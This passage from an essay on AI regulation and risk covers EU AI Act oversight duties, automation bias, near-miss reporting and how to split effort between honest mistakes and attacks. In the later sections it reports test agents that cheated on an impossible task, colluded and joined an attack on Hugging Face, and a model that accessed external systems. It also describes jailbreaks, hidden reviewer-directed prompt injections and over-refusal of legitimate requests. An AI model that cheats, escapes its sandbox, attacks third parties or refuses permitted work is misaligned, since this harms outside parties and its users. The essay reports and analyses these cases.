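The later postponed date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and the earlier one applies to stand-alone systems in sensitive fields. The law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lists employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services among these fields. An ordinary office chatbot or coding agent usually falls outside them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or routes insurance claims.

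The stricter duties would therefore have done little to help the analyst who pasted complaints into a chatbot or Alexey Grigorev, who lost his course database. Article 4 covers the tools they used, but it is the weakest of the five duties. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy.

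Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. White & Case advises businesses to record the measures they take, so an employer could plausibly comply by offering a course and noting who attended, even if no one's behaviour changed. The softer wording may reduce safety less than it seems to, because general knowledge of AI has uncertain effects on decisions.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The provider of a system that ranks job applicants would have to consider recruiters who use it for jobs it was not built for, as well as recruiters who use it as intended but never open the CVs of low-ranked applicants.

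Article 14 deals with over-reliance more directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

An inspector can easily confirm that a manual mentions automation bias, but can hardly prove that a reviewer had it in mind while working. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses the difficulty of enforcing the Act's awareness requirement and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Awareness may also achieve little by itself. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

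Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, including employers, to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). IAPP reports that, in practice, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and White & Case notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III, which does not include Article 73. But Chapter III does include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027. Even then, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. The exceptions are its outright bans, which apply regardless, and systems for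 public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

Few everyday mistakes will appear in these reports. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one of the aims. But the definition of a serious incident, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, requires actual harm:

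- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An error that a clerk catches in time is not a serious incident, however often it happens.

Florida's rule for court filings applies to the finished document, so it can cover errors from free chatbots that the Act's high-risk duties mostly miss. But only the person who files the document has to check it, and the rule puts no duty on the company that built the chatbot. The reporting laws in California and, from 2027, New York regulate developers, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that these laws do not require public disclosure.

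Part of the EU's amending law takes a user's intent into account. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A deployer breaks this ban only by using a system for that purpose, so accidental generation does not count. A provider can break it without wanting to harm anyone, if such images were a foreseeable result and the system lacked reasonable safeguards. The ban, which is aimed largely at malicious use, is scheduled to start a year before the first duties on human oversight.

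### What a real human check needs

An employer can record a document as "human reviewed" even if the reviewer barely looked at it. Suppose a clerk has seven hours to approve 140 AI summaries, and comparing each one with the original letter takes five minutes. The clerk can properly check at most 84 of them. The employer may still record all 140 as reviewed and blame the clerk for any error.

Hoffmann describes a person who watches a system, instead of deciding each case, as "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". That person also needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act. The drivers who got control back less than a second before a crash did not have that long.

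Competence requires knowing both the subject and the tool. Participants in the emissions experiment missed most of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A second reviewer helps only if they add knowledge or a separate judgement. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, 4% get past both, but if the second always follows the first, 20% do.

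For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately. Both may still give too much weight to the machine's answer, which Hoffmann calls anchoring bias. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in migration, border control, asylum and law enforcement, where faulty face-recognition matches have led to wrongful arrests.

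The authority to overrule a system is of little use to people who fear punishment for exercising it. Doctors who doubt a patient's opioid risk score can disregard it, but some fear losing their licences if they do. An employer can check for this problem by comparing what happens to reviewers who wrongly overrule the system with what happens to those who wrongly agree with it. If only those who wrongly overrule it get into trouble, most reviewers will learn to agree with it.

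Some failures show up only when someone looks at many decisions together. Suppose a system recommends refusing 300 benefit claims and reviewers reverse three of the refusals. They may have reversed so few because the system is excellent or because they are not paying attention. If an independent team re-examines 100 of the 297 upheld refusals and finds eight mistakes, about 24 of the 297 are probably wrong. The reviewers would then have caught only three of about 27 errors.

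Complaints can provide the same kind of information. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that set home-care hours for disabled people in Arkansas under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many people lost hours although their needs had not changed. Because the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, it miscalculated hours for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People kept complaining, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann recommends that deployers set up their own complaint procedures with human review, partly because many people cannot afford to sue.

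### Near-miss reports without blame

Employers could learn even more from people who catch or make errors if those people felt safe reporting them. American aviation has long addressed this by separating accidents from near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes detailed findings. Richards and colleagues note that aviation databases like the Board's inspired the AI Incident Database, which has no investigators and relies mainly on press reports that rarely explain the cause. When official investigators did examine a self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian, a researcher used their reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones.

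Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. NASA's analysts read each report, may call the sender for details, remove anything that identifies people and warn the industry about hazards. NASA has no power to punish the people who send reports.

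The FAA does not use these reports as evidence against the people who send them. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and they had no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

A similar system for AI could collect mistakes that no journalist will hear about. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 wrong summaries in a year, staff catch 950, and two of the other 50 lead to serious injury. A register of serious incidents would contain at most those two. If staff reported only one in ten of the errors they caught, a near-miss system would contain 95 reports, with first-hand accounts. The London summariser might have explained how easy it was to save the uncorrected draft, and ten similar reports would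 have been evidence of a problem with the software's design.

Near-miss reports would not show how common errors are, since nobody would know how many people caught one and did not report it. They would also reveal slips and caught errors much better than over-reliance, because someone who believes a wrong answer and never learns otherwise has nothing to report.

The immunity would be hard to copy. The FAA controls a pilot's licence, so a pilot has good reason to value its promise of immunity. Most office workers have no licence and are more afraid of their manager, who could dismiss them for pasting client records into a chatbot even if a regulator had promised them immunity. An employer can offer its own protection, but staff may doubt it if the same managers read the reports. An outside body could collect the reports, as NASA does, but it would receive confidential details about patients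 and clients.

AI errors also occur in far more kinds of work than aviation errors do. Analysts at a single national reporting system would have to understand wrong diagnoses, bad contracts and deleted databases. Separate systems for each profession would be easier to staff, but their analysts would take longer to notice that the same model was causing trouble in several professions.

Victims could reasonably object to a scheme that let people off entirely. The FAA waives only its own penalties, and an AI scheme could likewise still let patients claim compensation. Courts could easily try something similar by waiving the fine for a lawyer who reports an invented citation within ten days, before anyone else has noticed it. Lawyers would have a reason to recheck their filings, and judges would learn about errors that the other side had missed. An opponent who had already spent hours looking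 for the case could still ask for costs.

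## Weighing everyday mistakes against deliberate attacks

A hospital that pays for near-miss reports on its AI tools has less to spend on stopping fraudsters who clone a doctor's voice. Even if most failures are honest mistakes, it doesn't follow that most of the effort should go to preventing them, because that inference depends on two unstated assumptions, neither of which holds in general.

### From "most failures" to "most effort"

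Written out in full, the argument is:

- Most failures of deployed AI are honest mistakes by users.
- The most common kind of failure does the most harm.
- Most effort should go to whatever does the most harm.
- So most effort should go to preventing honest mistakes.

The opening claim is plausible but unproven. Malicious cases make up 43% of the largest incident collection, though the press misses most small errors. Of the agent incidents that did real harm, 86% involved no attacker, but the user was not always at fault.

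Even if most failures are mistakes by well-intentioned users, those mistakes may not do the most harm. Suppose, hypothetically, that an organisation suffers 1,000 mistakes a year that each cause 1 unit of harm, and one attack that causes 5,000 units. Mistakes would then be 99.9% of the failures but only 17% of the harm.

That does not mean that most of the money should go to stopping the attack. Spending should follow the harm that each pound prevents, which can differ greatly from the total harm a problem causes:

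value of a measure = expected harm it prevents ÷ what it costs

Suppose the same organisation knows how much harm each additional £10,000 would prevent:

| | First £10,000 | Second £10,000 | Third £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reducing mistakes** | 400 units | 150 units | 50 units |
| **Defending against the attack** | 250 units | 200 units | 150 units |

With only £10,000, the organisation should work on mistakes, although they cause far less harm in total than attacks. With £30,000, it should spend £10,000 on mistakes and £20,000 on defence against attacks, which would prevent 850 units of harm. Spending the whole £30,000 on either one would prevent only 600. Returns fall as spending rises because a sensible organisation starts with the measures that prevent the most harm per pound.

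Few organisations could fill in such a table. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence of how well AI risk management works in practice, partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. Counts of past incidents are easier to get, but they do not show what spending another £10,000 would achieve.

### Opponents who choose and adapt

A mistake can affect any file, while an attacker can look for the most valuable one. Suppose a company has 1,000 files, and exposing one of them would cost £1 million while exposing any other would cost £100. A mistake that exposes a random file costs about £1,100 on average. An attacker who can steal only one file will try to take the one that would cost the company £1 million.

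Attackers adapt to defences. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes an arms race over jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its provider's rules. It also reports that Mr. Deepfakes, a website for sexual deepfakes, shut down after press coverage and a new American law. Some research indicates that the site's users moved to other sites and that total activity did not fall.

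Attackers adapt to defences, which is a reason both for and against spending on them. A defence that worked well against last year's attacks will often prevent less harm than expected, so each pound spent on it achieves less. But removing it could bring back attacks that it currently deters. A bank may have few successful frauds because it spends heavily on stopping them, so a low number of frauds is a poor reason to cut the budget.

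The worst attacks may be missing from past counts. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of 100,000 units. The expected loss is 2,000 units a year, twice that from the 1,000 mistakes. Yet there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without such an attack, and even then an analyst could rule out only annual chances above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

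Biological weapons are a common example. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is still unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing laboratory work would hinder them. Rescorla points out that non-state groups have already made and used chemical weapons, so the question is how much AI adds to an existing danger.

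If the annual chance of the attack were 0.02% instead of 2%, its expected loss would fall from 2,000 units to 20, but ten years without an attack would barely help us tell which figure was right. Someone who multiplies a guessed probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any budget. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective measures and waiting may leave society vulnerable. One way to rely less on guesses is to choose measures that would be useful even if the guesses were wrong. Rescorla suggests restricting the materials needed for weapons, which would also hinder people who try to build them without AI.

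A serious incident doesn't require an attacker, either. Wang and colleagues recount that in July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents in environments it had meant to isolate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and discovered other agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent system had reached internal datasets and credentials.

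No attacker directed these agents, and the people who started the tests were presumably trying to measure a danger. The possibility of rare disasters is therefore a reason to spend on preventing all severe failures, including accidents. Many honest users could also suffer the same failure at once. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, in fields such as healthcare and finance.

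### What safety frameworks prioritise

Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society, but they do not rank attacks above mistakes. They say that including a risk does not necessarily imply that it is likely or severe. A good-faith user's mistake, such as trusting a false answer, has no category of its own. The false answer is a malfunction, but the user's tendency to trust it belongs under systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the space they give to weapons and hacking is not evidence that ordinary errors do less harm.

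AI developers prioritise risks mainly by severity. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced hacking, and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority add other risks, such as large-scale discrimination.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a framework for "managing catastrophic risks". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse, misalignment (when a model acts against people's intentions) and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) says its approach addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, under OpenAI's framework, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate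 or irreversible.

A false diagnosis in a medical summary would presumably fail at least the severity and novelty tests. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that a related OpenAI document defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. If a million people each lost $2,000 by following bad chatbot advice, they would lose $2 billion in total, but no single incident would come close to the $1 billion threshold.

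Developers also do safety work outside these frameworks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, explains that the company handles persuasion risks elsewhere, and OpenAI also tests whether its agents destroy users' work. The frameworks also cover dangers that don't come from attackers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests. The frameworks mostly separate severe dangers from smaller ones, regardless of intent.

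### Reasons to start with everyday mistakes

Everyday mistakes are already common and will likely become more numerous as use grows. If one task in 1,000 ends in a harmful mistake, doubling the tasks will double the harmful mistakes unless tools or habits improve. Attacks may increase too, because wider use gives attackers more targets, but their number also depends on how many people want to attack.

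Records probably understate the harm from mistakes. If only one in ten mistakes in the earlier example had been recorded, the 1,000 recorded mistakes would mean there were 10,000 in total. At 1 unit of harm each, they would do twice as much harm as the attack. However, the unrecorded mistakes are probably smaller on average than the recorded ones, and some attacks also go unnoticed.

Some mistakes are cheap to prevent because one company can fix the cause, as when a provider separates test data from live data for all its customers. But Hoffmann considers unintentional harm more complex to prevent than deliberate harm, because there is no attacker to target and several groups may have to act. That is probably true of over-reliance, which depends on the interface, the workload and the user's habits. The low cost of some fixes is therefore a good reason to make those fixes first, but a weak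 reason to spend most of the budget on good-faith mistakes in general.

An organisation can find out fairly quickly whether a measure against common mistakes works. If hospital staff miss errors in 50 of 1,000 summaries before a change to the screen and in 30 of 1,000 afterwards, the change probably helped. The hospital can't run the same test on a defence against an attack that it expects once in 50 years.

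Private companies may spend too little on preventing these mistakes. Bengio and colleagues explain that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A patient who gets worse after a doctor relied on a bad summary may never learn why, whereas a company that loses money to a fraudster usually has a strong reason to prevent another theft. This is an argument for public spending on everyday mistakes, but it also applies to some attacks. Bengio and colleagues give the example of non-consensual sexual imagery, which harms the victims but not the company behind the AI system.

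### Attacks that depend on good-faith users

A single incident can be both a mistake and an attack. Rescorla notes that writers often call a problem "safety" when nobody is malicious and "security" when someone is, but that the two can be hard to separate. Prompt injections and malicious add-ons, for example, often succeed only because a user opened a document or installed an add-on in good faith.

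Over-reliance can make such an attack more harmful. Rescorla cites 18 research papers found in 2025 to contain hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. A reviewer who submitted a chatbot's assessment of one of these papers could unknowingly have given the verdict its author wanted. It is unclear whether these attempts worked, although experiments suggest they could. A reviewer who also read the paper and formed an independent opinion would have been harder to mislead.

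Attackers can exploit a company's good faith as well. Hoffmann describes trolls who repeatedly reported videos by TikTok creators from minority groups to trigger automatic removal. The moderation system worked as TikTok had designed it, removing posts that enough people had reported.

Suppose that of 100 incidents, 60 involve only an honest mistake, 25 involve only an attacker, and 15 need both. Preventing every honest mistake would stop 75 incidents, and stopping every attacker would stop 40. If a manager counts the 15 shared incidents only as attacks, preventing honest mistakes will seem to stop 60 incidents instead of 75.

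### Measures that affect both kinds of harm

Narrow permissions can reduce both accidents and attacks. Rescorla recommends assuming, as a worst case, that the model in an agent is malicious, so that the possible damage depends mainly on what the agent can do. An agent that cannot send email cannot email a payroll file to a stranger, whether it has misunderstood its user or followed an attacker's instructions.

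When separate teams control the budgets for accidents and attacks, both may reject a measure that reduces harm from each. Suppose that in the earlier example, £10,000 spent on narrower permissions would prevent 300 units of harm from mistakes and 200 from the attack. If the team responsible for mistakes could prevent 400 units with its best alternative for the same money, and the security team could prevent 250 with its own, neither would choose narrower permissions. But narrower permissions would prevent 500 units in total, which makes them the best use of the first £10,000.

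Limiting what an agent can do also makes it less useful. Rescorla points out that agents become both more useful and more dangerous when they can do more. These limits also won't stop a planted instruction from distorting a review, or a user from believing an honest but wrong answer.

Stricter refusals may reduce attacks, but they also block legitimate requests. Hoffmann calls this a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", which arises because models lack the context to recognise malicious intent. For example, a safeguard against malicious software can make harmless programs worse.

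Honest users may respond to refusals in ways that create new risks. Rescorla observes that models sometimes refuse innocent requests, which encourages people to try again with a more persuasive prompt. Someone who pleads that they will lose their job if the model doesn't help is starting to behave a little like an attacker, which could make honest users and attackers harder to tell apart. An employee might also turn to an unapproved tool with weaker safeguards.

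Skilled attackers can avoid a provider's refusals by using open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Refusals can still stop less capable attackers, so a stricter refusal rule is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from attacks than it causes among honest users.

### Harm without a mistake or an attack

A system can also hurt people when it works properly and everyone uses it as intended. Hoffmann calls this *integration harm*, because it comes from introducing the system into a particular setting. Starbucks used software to schedule shifts according to how many customers it expected. Employees' hours changed constantly, often at short notice, which made their incomes unstable and their lives harder to plan. This could happen even when the software's predictions were accurate. The software saved money as intended, but Starbucks had not given enough weight to what its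 workers needed.

Chicago police introduced ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in 2016. A 2024 evaluation found that over the next six years it led to about 70 police dispatches a day, roughly twice as many as before. With more alerts to answer, officers were slower to reach people who had called 911 and less likely to arrest a suspect. Even an alert about real gunfire could have this effect by taking officers away from another call.

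Neither narrow permissions nor stricter refusals would have prevented these harms. Hoffmann recommends assessing a system's effects before adopting it and consulting the people it will affect. A budget divided only between user error and attacks might leave no money for this work. Chicago could have tried the sensors in a few districts and compared emergency response times there with those elsewhere before deciding whether to extend the system.
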